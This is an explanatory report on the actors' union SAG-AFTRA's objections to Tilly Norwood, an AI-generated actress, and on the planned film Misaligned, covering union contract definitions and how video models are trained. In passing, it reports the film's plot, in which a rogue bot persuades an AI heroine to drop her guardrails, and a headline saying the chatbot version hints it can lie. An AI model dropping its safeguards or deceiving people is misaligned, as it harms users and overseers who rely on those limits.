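# The actors' union SAG-AFTRA on Tilly Norwood and the film Misaligned

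## The film, the character and what the union said

Tilly Norwood is a fictional young actress that the London production company Particle6 made with generative AI, software that produces images, video, speech or text on request. The character first appeared in July 2025. On 6 July 2026, Particle6 announced that the character would star in a feature film, a comedy-drama called *Misaligned*. Many news reports of the announcement also quoted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, as saying that the character has "no life experience to draw from" and "no emotion". The union wrote those words on 30 September 2025, nine months before Particle6 announced the film.

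SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, says it represents about 160,000 people, including actors, stunt performers, puppeteers, singers, voiceover artists and broadcast journalists. Its power over film production comes from contracts, which bind only the producers that sign them. These "signatory producers" accept the union's terms on pay, working conditions and, since 2023, AI.

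Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress, comedian and writer with a master's degree in physics, founded Particle6 in 2015. The company calls itself an "AI-first and AI-hybrid" developer of films and programmes, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*, and her team went through some 2,000 iterations of Tilly Norwood before showing the character to the public. In 2025 van der Velden also set up Xicoia, an AI "talent studio" to manage and make money from digital characters, of which she planned more than 40. In a statement that Comics Beat quoted that autumn, she said the next generation of cultural icons would be synthetic, "stars who never tire, never age".

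### From a sketch to the Zurich Summit

The character's first job was a comedy sketch, *AI Commissioner*, released in July 2025, according to Fox Business' *SAG-AFTRA condemns AI 'synthetic performers' after artificial actress goes viral*. It parodies making a television show with AI. AI generated the sketch and ChatGPT wrote it, according to the University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*. Norwood's part lasts 20 seconds, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025). The character also appeared in clips on social media, but only delivered monologues to the camera, so nobody could tell whether it could play a scene with another actor, according to a public-radio report that Michigan Public (2025) carried on 1 October.

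The argument in Hollywood started with a talk, rather than with the 20 seconds of parody. Van der Velden gave the talk on 27 September 2025 at the Zurich Summit, the industry conference of the Zurich Film Festival. She presented Norwood as a performer whom talent agents wanted to represent, and suggested that studios were quietly interested in AI performers too. Her company would name the agency in "a few months", according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort*. The evidence for this interest was van der Velden's own word. *AI ‘Actor’ Sparks Industry Backlash*, in the trade paper Backstage, used "allegedly" when describing the interest from agents and studios, and The A.V. Club's article treated the whole debut as little more than a publicity stunt.

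Stunt or not, the mention of agents suggested that the character would be looking for the same parts as the union's members, and actors took it that way. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) recalls that Emily Blunt called the idea "really, really scary" and that Natasha Lyonne wanted the guilds to boycott any agency that got involved. Whoopi Goldberg was calmer, and thought audiences could still tell the difference because "we move differently". In October Amy Poehler called Norwood a "stupid robot" in her *Saturday Night Live* monologue, according to Williams in *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood to star in comedy feature film Misaligned*.

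### The statement, sentence by sentence

SAG-AFTRA responded on September 30, 2025, three days after the Zurich talk. Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces the press release with a Los Angeles dateline and that date. Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025), published that evening, quotes from the release.

The union's statement is six sentences long. In the first, the union declares that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered", which combines a factual claim with a wish that no evidence could settle. It then says it opposes "the replacement of human performers by synthetics". In the union's contracts, a "synthetic" is roughly an AI-made figure that stands in for a human performer without copying any real one. The union objects here to replacement, not to every use of AI on screen or even every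 AI character. A producer could therefore argue that an AI character doesn't replace anyone if no human would have played the role.

Starting in the third sentence, the union made two claims about Norwood. The first was that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program. The second was that the program learned from the work of "countless professional performers" "without permission or compensation". The union named no program, performer or film, so anyone who wants to check the second accusation has to look for evidence elsewhere.

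In the fourth sentence, the one newspapers repeated in July 2026, the union wrote that Norwood has no life experience and no emotion, and that "from what we've seen" audiences have no interest in computer-generated content "untethered from the human experience". The lack of life experience, which few people would dispute, counts against a performance only if good acting requires such experience, and the union assumed this without stating it. The remark about audiences is instead a factual claim about what people will watch, and the union hedged it twice. "From what we've seen" limits it to the evidence of September 2025, when there was very little to see, and "untethered" seems to exclude work in which human writers and directors supply the experience.

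In the fifth sentence the union turned to jobs. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes it as saying that the character "doesn't solve any 'problem'" but creates one, that of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". The union said this threatens performers' livelihoods and devalues human artistry. "Stolen" repeats the training accusation in a harsher word, so it is only as well supported as that accusation. The claim about work was a forecast. Norwood's only credit was one sketch, and the union did not point to any actor who had lost a role to it.

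The last sentence warns producers who have signed the union's contracts that they must tell the union before using a synthetic performer and bargain over it. This is the only sentence in the statement with legal force, and it binds only producers who have signed. The contract has changed since the statement. The union's current agreement with the big studios took effect on 1 July 2026, five days before Particle6 announced its film.

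The Canadian performers' union ACTRA and its British counterpart, Equity, also rejected Tilly Norwood that Thursday. The headline of TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions* included the phrase "nothing but lines of code". Equity's response is relevant because Particle6 is a British company. Michigan Public reported that SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, described Norwood more mildly on public radio as "an artificially intelligent construct".

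### Van der Velden's defence

Van der Velden replied in an Instagram post to people who had "expressed anger over the creation of my AI character". She wrote that Norwood is "a piece of art" that does not replace a person, and that it starts conversations as other art has done. She compared AI to a new paintbrush. She argued that it would open up new ways to tell stories without taking anything away from live acting, as animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery had done. She added that she was an actor herself and that no AI character could take away "the craft or joy of human performance".

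Williams presents this post as a response to both the union's statement and Poehler's monologue. But Bloomberg was already quoting the post on 30 September, so it cannot be a response to Poehler's October monologue, and van der Velden may well have written it before the union's statement too. That would explain why the post only loosely addresses that statement. Van der Velden discusses replacement at length, but the passages quoted in the press do not address the charge that the software learned from actors' work without permission.

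One argument in the post directly answers the union. She wrote that AI characters should "be judged as part of their own genre", on their own merits and not against human actors. Fortune (2025) quoted this passage, along with her description of Norwood as "experimentation, not substitution". If that is right, "not an actor" is no insult and she could accept it, since animated characters are not actors either. But she had not promoted Norwood that way. She had talked about agents in Zurich, and had said she wanted the character to become the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. When a television interviewer asked her about that remark in December 2025, she answered that taking actors' jobs was "absolutely not my plan", according to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). By March 2026, when Particle6 released a music video in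 which Norwood appears to sing about the backlash, she was saying that people were taking the character "far too seriously" and that it was "a bit of fun".

### The film that Particle6 announced

*Misaligned* came four months after the music video. The title is a term from AI safety research for a system whose aims have drifted from those its makers intended, and the plot follows from that idea. The film is set in the "Tillyverse", a surreal digital world somewhere in the Cloud. The synopsis quoted in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'* (Stein, 2026) describes Tilly, the heroine, as an AI without a body, a childhood or any "lived experience of her own", but with access to everyone else's. A "seductive rogue bot from the dark web" persuades her to drop her guardrails, the limits developers build into an AI system, and to start having desires and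 ambitions. She grows more famous as she becomes more human, but she also begins to feel shame because her existence depends on "the whole of humanity".

The heroine has no lived experience and is made from other people's lives. The union's statement complains of both, and the film turns the first into a character trait and the second into a source of guilt. Particle6 has not said that the writers worked from the statement, though van der Velden did promise that "art will most definitely be imitating life", and Pierrepont also thinks the film takes the controversy as its premise. When a newspaper prints the synopsis and the union's words a few lines apart, the union seems to be answering the synopsis, but any influence would have run from the statement to the film.

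Particle6 calls the production a "hybrid". According to *AI “actress” Tilly Norwood to lead new movie* (Ritman, 2026), directors, writers and editors from ordinary film and television are to work beside AI specialists, and the company wants to build AI training and mentoring into the job. Televisual reported that Particle6's own staff of 30 or more, some of them actors, had already gone through such retraining. Before the announcement, the studio spent months making test scenes with Norwood to find out whether its tools could produce scripted drama that moves an audience, and whether the character could carry a story as the lead. Van der Velden concluded that AI can support this kind of filmmaking, but "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time".

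It is still unclear how much of the film will be made by people. Particle6 bills *Misaligned* as its first full-length AI feature, and the Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) describes a film that the studio will produce "almost entirely using AI", but with writers, technicians and actors in essential roles. Other outlets, drawing on the announcement, list directors, writers and editors but not actors. The actors could appear on screen opposite Norwood or work off screen.

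The second possibility is a real one because Norwood has three modes. Taffy Brodesser-Akner described them in her May 2026 *New York Times Magazine* profile of Norwood, in a passage reprinted alongside Ritman's report. In one, software generates the appearance, movement and voice from a written prompt. In another, a living person, so far van der Velden, acts the part while motion-capture equipment records her, and the result appears on screen as Norwood. The third is for live conversation, and Brodesser-Akner used it for her interview. Particle6 has not said which mode it will use for *Misaligned*. If the film relied on motion capture, it would have a human performance at its centre, and several of the union's sentences would describe it poorly.

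### Whether the union has commented on the film

Some of the July coverage would lead a reader to think that the union had commented on the film. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*, dated 7 July 2026, gives the sentence about life experience and emotion in its subheading and attributes it in the present tense ("the actors union says"), though the wording comes from the 2025 press release. Pierrepont, writing from Los Angeles for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the union "said" Norwood was not an actor and "warned" producers about their contracts, without dating either statement.

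Other reporters dated the statement more carefully. Williams placed it "last year". Hot Press wrote in *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned* (2026) that the union had "previously" denounced the character, and Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role*, linked the condemnation to the talk of agents in September 2025.

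ABC News asked SAG-AFTRA and Actors' Equity, the American stage actors' union, for comment on the day of the announcement. No reply from either has surfaced, and web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no other SAG-AFTRA statement about *Misaligned*. The searches could have missed a brief comment to a single reporter, but SAG-AFTRA almost certainly did not issue a formal statement like the one in 2025, because dozens of outlets would have reported it.

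The union has given no sign of changing its mind, and its opposition to replacing actors would presumably apply to a feature film as much as to a sketch. The rest of its September 2025 statement depends more on when it was written. By then the union had seen audiences respond only to one sketch and a few clips, and it cited the old contract. It was also writing about a character who was supposedly about to get an agent and was looking for work in other people's productions, whereas in *Misaligned* the studio has cast its own creation in its own film. The filmmaker Luke Barnett made this last point more rudely in July. "The industry isn't hiring Tilly Norwood," he wrote on X, in a post that Hot Press quoted, and he called the affair a scam.

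### Where the film stands in December 2026

In July *Misaligned* was in early development, with no release date. Two details in the reports went further than the announcement. ABC News wrote that the film had key collaborators attached, but Televisual and Ritman both wrote that they were "currently being attached", which is probably accurate. Williams wrote that van der Velden would "helm" the film, which normally means direct it, but the announcement, as the trade press reported it, named no director.

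Five months later, on 1 December, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026) still lists *Misaligned* among the company's confirmed projects. It reports that Particle6 has hired its first scripted producer, Laura Hafes, whose credits include *The Crown*, to lead development on the studio's hybrid films. Hafes said of such films in general that AI may enhance their worlds but that "real actors, directors and the crews behind them" bring them to life. This is the clearest hint so far that people will act in them. Creamer mentions no director, cast, financier or distributor for *Misaligned*, and none has turned up elsewhere.

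Rob Minkoff, who co-directed *The Lion King*, has meanwhile joined Particle6 to develop a different film, *Storm Dogs*, according to Taylor (2026) in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff*. The family adventure follows five dogs who bring a lost two-year-old home through a storm, and it will mix live-action performance with photorealistic animated characters.

Van der Velden told Creamer that her company's team had grown sixfold in just over a year, and an interactive version of Norwood became available to the public in the autumn. She plans to raise new capital in 2027 and is considering acquisitions, according to C21Media's *Tilly Norwood prodco Particle6 plans to raise capital, eyes acquisitions* (2026), but money raised for the company would not necessarily fund the film. The Canadian critic Richard Crouse suspected in July that the announcement was partly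 a bid for publicity, as Vennavally-Rao reported. He could still be right, since the film has a synopsis and a star but no named director. Many ordinary films are at the same stage in their first year, and a good number of them are never made.

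## What counts as an actor, a synthetic or a digital replica

SAG-AFTRA's claim that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" is harder to check than it looks because people use the word "actor" in three ways. It can mean a person who learns a part and plays it. It can mean an employee, with a contract, a wage and perhaps a union. It can also mean the figure on screen, as when a viewer points and asks "who's that actor?" When a human being plays the part, all three meanings describe the same individual, so nobody has to specify which one they mean. Norwood doesn't fit all three, so checking the union's claim requires specifying the meaning.

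The union's strongest argument is about employment. It bargains for people who can sign a contract, turn down a scene, collect a wage and go on strike, and Norwood can do none of that. If a talent agency had signed the character in 2025, its client would in practice have been van der Velden's company. Marie Kelly, chief negotiator of the Canadian union ACTRA, made the point more bluntly in a statement quoted by TheWrap, complaining that a synthetic performer "doesn't eat, consume goods, pay taxes". That is true, but nobody had proposed that Norwood should join a union or pay taxes.

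SAG-AFTRA denied that anybody is acting when Norwood appears. It did not deny that Norwood exists as a figure on screen, which is plainly true, and the same sentence of the statement goes on to call Norwood "a character generated by a computer program".

ACTRA and the British union Equity also denied that Norwood is an actor. Kelly called Norwood's existence "nothing but lines of code, wrongfully based and programmed from actual human performance". Shannon Sailing, who organises audio and new media workers for Equity, said in an interview quoted by the entertainment news site mxdwn, "She is an AI tool. Or it is an AI tool." Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, told Sky News that a computer program had made something "fundamentally disconnected from the work of acting".

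Calling Norwood a "tool" is a slightly different criticism from calling it "code", because a tool has a user, and that person might be performing, much as a puppeteer does. Van der Velden would accept Sailing's description of Norwood as a tool, since she compares AI to a paintbrush herself, and in the music video of March 2026 Norwood appears to sing "I'm just a tool, but I've got life". She could not accept Fleming's description of it as code, because by then she was supplying some of the acting.

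### The contract's definition of a synthetic

The union and the studios have a narrower term for figures like Norwood. Their 2023 contract used "synthetic performer", which the 2026 contract shortens to "synthetic". The new term better fits the union's position that Norwood is not an actor. When the union announced that position in September 2025, its contract still used the word "performer" for such figures.

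SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement with the studios, has the original definition. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the current one, which is almost the same. A digital figure is a synthetic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Generative AI produced it. The 2023 text describes this as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content based on those patterns", and leaves out conventional computer-generated imagery and visual effects. A digital human that artists model and animate by hand is therefore not a synthetic, however lifelike it looks.
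- The producer has hired no human performer for the role.
- Its makers intend it to give the "clear impression" of a natural performer, meaning a real human one, and it succeeds. A figure that aims at realism and ends up looking like a waxwork fails this condition.
- Viewers cannot recognise it as any particular real performer.
- No human being supplies its voice.

The condition about a clear impression is hard to apply to Norwood, because characters in the sketch *AI Commissioner* introduce Norwood as an actress made entirely by AI, and most people who have heard the name know this. Read literally, the definition would stop covering a synthetic once it was widely known to be one. The condition makes more sense if it refers to how the figure looks on screen, and the union must read it that way, because it invoked the contract in a statement about Norwood. Broadcast International's *Particle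 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*, an article that accompanied the sketch, described what "appears to be a talking, waving, bona fide person". Arbitrators have probably never had to settle the point. In May 2026, two people at studios told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that using synthetics was still hypothetical for them.

The 2023 contract also excludes non-human characters, which studios have long generated without a performer. It is unclear whether the heroine of *Misaligned*, an AI with no body, counts as a "human role".

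### Copies of real people

A digital replica is a copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. The contract classifies replicas by how they came about. An "employment-based" replica shows a performer employed on the film in scenes he or she did not play. Under the 2023 terms, this category covered only replicas that the performer had physically helped to make, usually by being scanned. The 2026 contract extends the same protection to replicas that a producer builds from ordinary footage. An "independently created" replica shows a recognizable performer playing a character in a film he or she was not hired for.

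For either kind of digital replica, the producer generally needs the performer's consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" and normally has to pay the performer. If the replica is used in scenes the actor would otherwise have played, the actor earns wages for the days the work would have taken, unless the actor's fee already covers them. The 2023 contract left the price of independently created replicas to negotiation. The new contract sets a minimum of a day performer's rate and adds residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again, wherever a human performance would have earned them.

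Some figures fall between the categories. If a producer names a performer and a facial feature in a prompt, and the resulting face has that performer's recognizable eyes or mouth, the producer must get the performer's consent and bargain over the use. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, gives the example of a woman with one performer's eyes, another's nose and a third's mouth, which requires the consent of all three.

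Norwood seems to fall on the synthetic side of this line. Van der Velden told Priestley (*Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*) that she wanted an original character and "didn't want to infringe on anyone's likeness". The prompts quoted in Brodesser-Akner (2026), *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)*, the first half of the *New York Times Magazine* profile, include "symmetrical features" and "captivating green eyes", and name no performer. But many of the roughly 2,000 attempts looked like Kim Kardashian, and a film using one of those could have needed her permission. Equity said in 2025 that it was supporting a member who believed her image had been used to create Norwood. If she were right, and viewers could recognise her, Norwood would be a replica and the producer would need her consent.

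A synthetic and a digital replica can be impossible to tell apart on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference, he said, is that a replica comes from a union performer who can consent and who is owed money. Under the 2026 contract, digital replication can even count as human performance when a producer has to justify using a synthetic. Van der Velden likes to imagine actors drinking margaritas on the beach while their digital twins work, and for this purpose that work could count as human performance. The contract's distinction between human and synthetic thus depends much more on whom a producer has to ask and pay than on who was acting when the camera ran.

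### Who moves and voices Tilly Norwood

Norwood's own classification depends on which of the three modes Particle6 uses: generated from a prompt, acted by a human, or conversational.

*AI Commissioner*, the sketch of July 2025, is a clear example of generated performance. Broadcast International lists the ten pieces of software Van der Velden used and what each one did. Veo 3, Google's video generator, made characters and their voices, and Seedance turned still images into video. ElevenLabs, a speech generator, copied and repaired voices, presumably so that each character sounded the same from shot to shot. The audience saw no human body and heard no human voice. Norwood meets every condition for a synthetic in the sketch, and the rest of the cast apparently does too.

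For the music video, *Take the Lead*, cameras instead filmed van der Velden acting without a motion-capture suit, and software laid Norwood's appearance over hers. Particle6's press release *AI Superstar Tilly Norwood Drops Debut Musical Comedy Video* (2026) says van der Velden "actually acted out Tilly's performance" and calls her the "real-life actor behind the AI actor". A clip the company posted the next day shows the two on a split screen, making the same punch on the word "fake".

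The singing voice almost certainly isn't hers. The release credits the song to Suno, a music generator, while Brodesser-Akner credits ChatGPT, perhaps because one program wrote the words and the other the music. Particle6 lists an actor among the roles in its team of 18 but no singer. So a woman moved Norwood's face and body while a program supplied the voice. The definition's voice condition ignores movement, so a figure still counts as "not voiced by a natural person" even if someone acts the whole part with her face and body.

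Such a figure could fall outside the definition, which requires that the producer has hired nobody for the role. Van der Velden owns the company, and whether she had an "employment arrangement" as a performer in her own video is a legal question. The answer would be clearer on a union film, because since 2023 the contract has covered the "performance capture actor", who gives facial expressions and body movements, under a director, for a digital character. It excludes "motion capture", meaning the recording of someone's movements for reference or compositing. Journalists use the two terms interchangeably, but Van der Velden's work on the video looks much more like performance capture.

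Particle6 says the technique became available only in 2026, so when SAG-AFTRA called Norwood a character generated by a computer program in 2025, it accurately described how the character moved and spoke. Even then, Van der Velden could point to the humans involved, and her essay for *Variety* began by insisting on the "real person" behind Norwood. The union answered in a further statement, which Brodesser-Akner quotes: "Yes, there is human effort in assembling synthetic imagery or voices". By choosing the word "assembling", the union admitted the labour but denied that it was acting. The word describes the sketch well, but not a video in which a trained actress plays the part with her own face. TheWrap observed in March 2026 that the technique made Norwood less wholly synthetic than before.

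Van der Velden has used the same method for drama. *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026) reports that a successful film director, who asked not to be named, flew to London to shoot several scenes of a workplace drama with Norwood. Van der Velden acted the scenes, and the director found her to be quite a good actor. The union is still right that Norwood is "not an actor", since Norwood is the part van der Velden played, but its phrase "generated by a computer program" leaves out van der Velden's acting.

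No human moves or voices Norwood in conversation. ChatGPT composes the replies, ElevenLabs turns them into speech, and a system from the company Tavus combines the speech with a moving face. When Brodesser-Akner first interviewed Norwood, over a laptop in a London club, the head swelled and shrank each time the software processed a question. By the next day the swelling had stopped and the pauses were shorter. Mark Whelan, who runs strategy and operations at Particle6, had read the transcript and changed the prompts, using advice from ChatGPT on how to make Norwood seem more natural.

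The contract's definition barely applies to the conversational version of Tilly Norwood, because a chat is not a motion picture, though footage of one could end up in a film. The conversational version also tells people that it is an AI. When asked where it came from, it replied that as an AI it was "not from anywhere in the human sense".

At a press conference in September 2026, Tilly Norwood answered questions in French, Italian and German but refused a request to improvise, according to Ζώταλη's HuffPost Greece article *Tilly Norwood* (2026). Yet nobody scripts its answers, so in a sense it improvises all of them. In a Fortune interview that November, *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026), it gave an answer that an actor playing a sardonic robot might well have come up with, calling guilt "a very human feeling" and doubting that it had "the hardware for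 it".

None of the published videos whose production Particle6 has explained gives Norwood a human voice. A human voice would change her classification. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a bulletin for members, says that a digital character voiced by a live performer "is not a 'synthetic performer'". A producer could therefore generate a photorealistic woman from prompts, hire someone to record her lines in an afternoon, and have no synthetic performer in the film. The union presumably accepts this because recording lines is paid work under its contract, but the actor who would have played the woman on camera still loses the part.

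### Creatures, cartoons and dead actors

Van der Velden defends Norwood by pointing to things that audiences already accept. "Think Avatar," she told Priestley when explaining how she acts the part. The blue aliens in those films are digital figures driven by human actors. Nobody calls the alien an actor; the credit goes to the person whose expressions it reproduces, and the union's contract covers that person's work. Norwood in the music video works the same way but looks human, which matters because viewers know that someone must be playing a blue alien but have no reason to wonder whether someone is playing what looks like a young Englishwoman.

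Anonymity can suit the person who plays a digital character. Van der Velden told TheWrap that she made Norwood partly so that she could work in film and television without the drawbacks of fame. She also imagines unknown actors becoming famous by playing well-known digital characters, as the voice actresses and singers of the animated hit *KPop Demon Hunters* did. Producers would have to name these actors publicly for that to happen.

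Van der Velden also compares Norwood to a cartoon. She told Priestley, "Tilly is my Mickey Mouse," and said in FEED Magazine's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood* that she sees the character "more as animation". Mickey Mouse is far from being a synthetic, because nobody mistakes him for a human, artists draw him, and a person speaks his lines. The union considers that person a performer, and SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024) tells voice actors that the replica rules protect a voice in the same way as a face. Unlike Mickey Mouse, the generated Norwood in the sketch has no actor supplying her voice.

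Silent cartoon characters have no voice actor either, but they can still be expressive because the animators, in a sense, do the acting when they decide each facial expression. Brodesser-Akner objects to the comparison, arguing that visual effects take craftspeople thousands of hours, while AI imagery takes seconds and a simple instruction. Van der Velden would answer that the two-minute sketch took her about a month. She spent much of that month describing what she wanted and rejecting what she got, which is closer to directing than to drawing.

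Recreations of dead actors are the hardest of these cases to classify in ordinary language, though the contract deals with them easily. Mark Cassidy of ComicBookMovie.com notes that some people see little difference between a fully AI performer and the return of Peter Cushing in *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016), made 22 years after Cushing's death. But a living actor, Guy Henry, played that part on set, and effects artists replaced his face with Cushing's. A newer example is the AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. According to IBM, it debuted in 2026 at CinemaCon, a trade convention for cinema owners.

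Under the current contract, figures like these would be digital replicas because audiences recognise the men. If the actor did not consent while alive, a producer would need consent from whoever controls his rights, or from the union if nobody can find that person. People still call Kilmer an actor even when he did none of the acting, because the word refers to the man and his career, but Norwood has no earlier career for it to refer to.

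### Could the software be the performer?

A serious argument for calling the generated Norwood a performer rests on how the software turns instructions into pictures. While making the sketch, van der Velden needed a doubtful reading of a line asking whether Norwood could cry on Graham Norton's chat show. The software stressed the wrong word, so she had to describe the emotion and try again. She told Broadcast International that it was "like instructing an actor really". When Brodesser-Akner asked for a breakup scene, she had four versions within four seconds, "most of them passable, none of them great", full of expressions and timing that she had not specified.

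Something turned her request into a particular look and a particular pause. On a film set, the actor does that job and the director makes the request. If performing means doing that job, whatever does it is a performer, even without a wage or union card. Someone who thinks acting requires feeling will reject this definition of performing. But the unions don't answer the argument by using the words "code" and "tool", because a tool such as a paintbrush doesn't offer four versions of a breakup.

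Even so, the argument is a better case for calling the software a performer than for calling Norwood one. The programs that generated Norwood in *AI Commissioner* also generated the television executives, and at one stage the sketch had almost 20 characters. If the programs were acting, they were acting all of the parts. Norwood is a face, a voice, a name and a backstory that Particle6 owns. The company could replace every program and still have Norwood, just as James Bond survives a change of actor. Brodesser-Akner points out that the internet already had plenty of AI actresses, and that Norwood was just the first with a name. On this view, the union was right to call Norwood a character, whether or not the software counts as a performer.

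This could change if a single system stored the character's memory and decided on its own how to play a scene. Particle6 told Priestley that it was building a "prompt terminal for her brain" so that film-makers could work with Norwood directly. But TheWrap reported in March 2026 that van der Velden had backed away from presenting Norwood as a fully independent actor, and she told FEED Magazine, "I'm in control of what Tilly does." Particle6's website for Norwood still has "AI actress" in its title, but the text underneath invites visitors to chat with "an AI character".

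## Whether Tilly Norwood was built from actors' work without permission

SAG-AFTRA's most serious accusation is that the program behind Tilly Norwood was trained on the work of "countless professional performers" who gave no permission and received no pay. The program very probably was trained on performers' work, although only the software companies could prove it. The claim about permission is harder to judge because it depends on whose permission a software company needs, and American law usually doesn't require the film actor's.

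The union referred to "a computer program", but Van der Velden used ten programs for the first sketch alone, and their makers trained them on different material. The accusation could therefore be true of the video generator but not of the program that cleaned up the sound.

### How a model learns from a performance

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damaged pictures. Suppose a company has a two-second clip of an actress turning round at a sound, captioned "startled woman turns". The training software adds random speckle to the frames, and the model estimates which speckle the software added. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next estimate a little better. It does this with millions of clips and at every level of damage, up to frames that are pure speckle.

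A model can only get good at this by learning regularities, such as where the eyes sit in a face, whether the head turns before the shoulders, and what a mouth tends to do when the caption contains the word "startled". To make a new clip, the software starts from noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Van der Velden gave Priestley a rough version of this account, saying that the network learns the shape of a female face from "billions and billions" of pieces of data and then "de-noises".

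The finished model stores weights, not the clips themselves. Each clip changed those weights slightly, so a generated startled turn depends a little on every actress who turned round in the training footage, and usually hardly at all on any one of them. The Sam Fox School's *Training and Critiquing AI through Art with Tiffany Calvert*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a model that engineers there trained on 650 of an artist's images, which produces a new picture and does not "collage bits and pieces" of the originals.

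That is a fair description of the normal case, but a model can memorise a picture, most easily one that appears many times in its training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most repeated pictures in its training data and recovered about a hundred near-copies. A famous actor's publicity photograph is more likely to be memorised than a single shot of an actor in a minor role.

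SAG-AFTRA made the general complaint that Norwood was built from many actors' work without permission. A performer who says she recognises her own face in Norwood is making a much more specific claim, which would need different evidence.

### How Particle6 arrived at the face

Van der Velden first saw generative video at a London conference in 2024 and decided to make an actress to show other people in her business what it could do. According to Brodesser-Akner, Van der Velden began by telling ChatGPT that they would create "the most famous actress together". One early result looked like anime and another like a character from a fantasy video game. Later ones had three legs, six fingers on one hand, or a second head growing out of the first. Van der Velden wanted a face that seemed to mix all the ethnicities found in England, with pores like a real person's. Her team learned that simple prompts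 worked better than complicated ones. After about 2,000 attempts she asked for freckles, and on 6 March 2025 she told her staff that the character was called Tilly Norwood.

The detailed accounts say that Particle6's team typed requests, looked at the results and kept the ones it liked. None of that changes a model's weights. CBS News wrote that the team "gradually taught her to act", which makes it sound as if Particle6 had instead trained a model on performances.

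Studios can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own material. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes artists fine-tuning Veo and Imagen, Google's image generator, to keep a short film true to its designs. Particle6 might have done the same with its own pictures of Norwood to keep the face consistent from shot to shot, but it has not said so. Even then, the actors' contribution would be in the original model, which somebody else had trained.

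It isn't clear which model produced Tilly Norwood's face. Broadcast International published a list of ten programs used for the July sketch, including Veo 3 and Imagen 4. Google released those two on 20 May 2025, so neither can have made the face, which van der Velden had already named in March. ChatGPT could have drawn it, since she was typing her requests there, but she has told reporters only that she used publicly available tools.

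Information about the later work is just as incomplete. IBM noted in July 2026 that Particle6 had not disclosed its tools for *Misaligned*. On Particle6's website for the character, a picture advertising a short film called *Architectrix* has a file name that begins "openart-gpt-image-2-edit". This suggests that someone edited the picture with an OpenAI image model through the website OpenArt, but it is weak evidence of how Particle6 made the feature film.

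### What is known about the training footage

Google has come closest to confirming the union's accusation. In June 2025 it confirmed to CNBC that it trains AI models on videos from YouTube, which it owns, and CNBC reported that these models include Veo 3. Google said it used only some of the videos and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies. YouTube hosts many trailers, television clips and actors' showreels, so any large sample would almost certainly contain professional performances. Google can argue that it had permission, because people who upload videos accept terms that give YouTube broad rights to use them. But the person who uploads a scene is rarely the actor in it and often doesn't own the footage.

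Van der Velden used software from another video company, Runway, with an image model called Flux to vary the sketch's characters and settings. In July 2024 the technology site 404 Media published a leaked spreadsheet that appeared to list training sources for one of Runway's models, including the YouTube channels of Disney and Netflix. Runway did not confirm that it had used those sources, and Particle6 may have used a different Runway model.

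The evidence about Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, comes from its output. TheWrap reported that a user of Seedance 2.0 quickly made a lifelike clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fist fight, and that studios responded with cease-and-desist demands. A model that can draw both men from a written prompt must have learned their faces from pictures of them. However, Van der Velden's sketch used an earlier version, and users of such tools can also supply reference pictures.

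The best evidence about any Norwood production concerns singers, whom SAG-AFTRA also represents. Particle6 used Suno to make the song in its March 2026 music video, as Futurism also reported. In an August 2024 court filing, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Professional singers must have made many of those recordings. But the video came out five months after the union's statement, so the union cannot have been referring to it.

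The rejected versions of Norwood are also evidence of what the software learned from. Besides the Kim Kardashian lookalikes, one resembled the video game heroine Lara Croft, though the published prompts name neither. Most were "too porny", and a number appeared half-dressed on a bed. Brodesser-Akner guesses that the software had learned mainly from what is most plentiful online, home videos and pornography. If she is right, Norwood's face may derive more from influencers and adult performers than from members of SAG-AFTRA. Many of those influencers and adult performers are also professional performers, and nobody seems to have asked their permission either.

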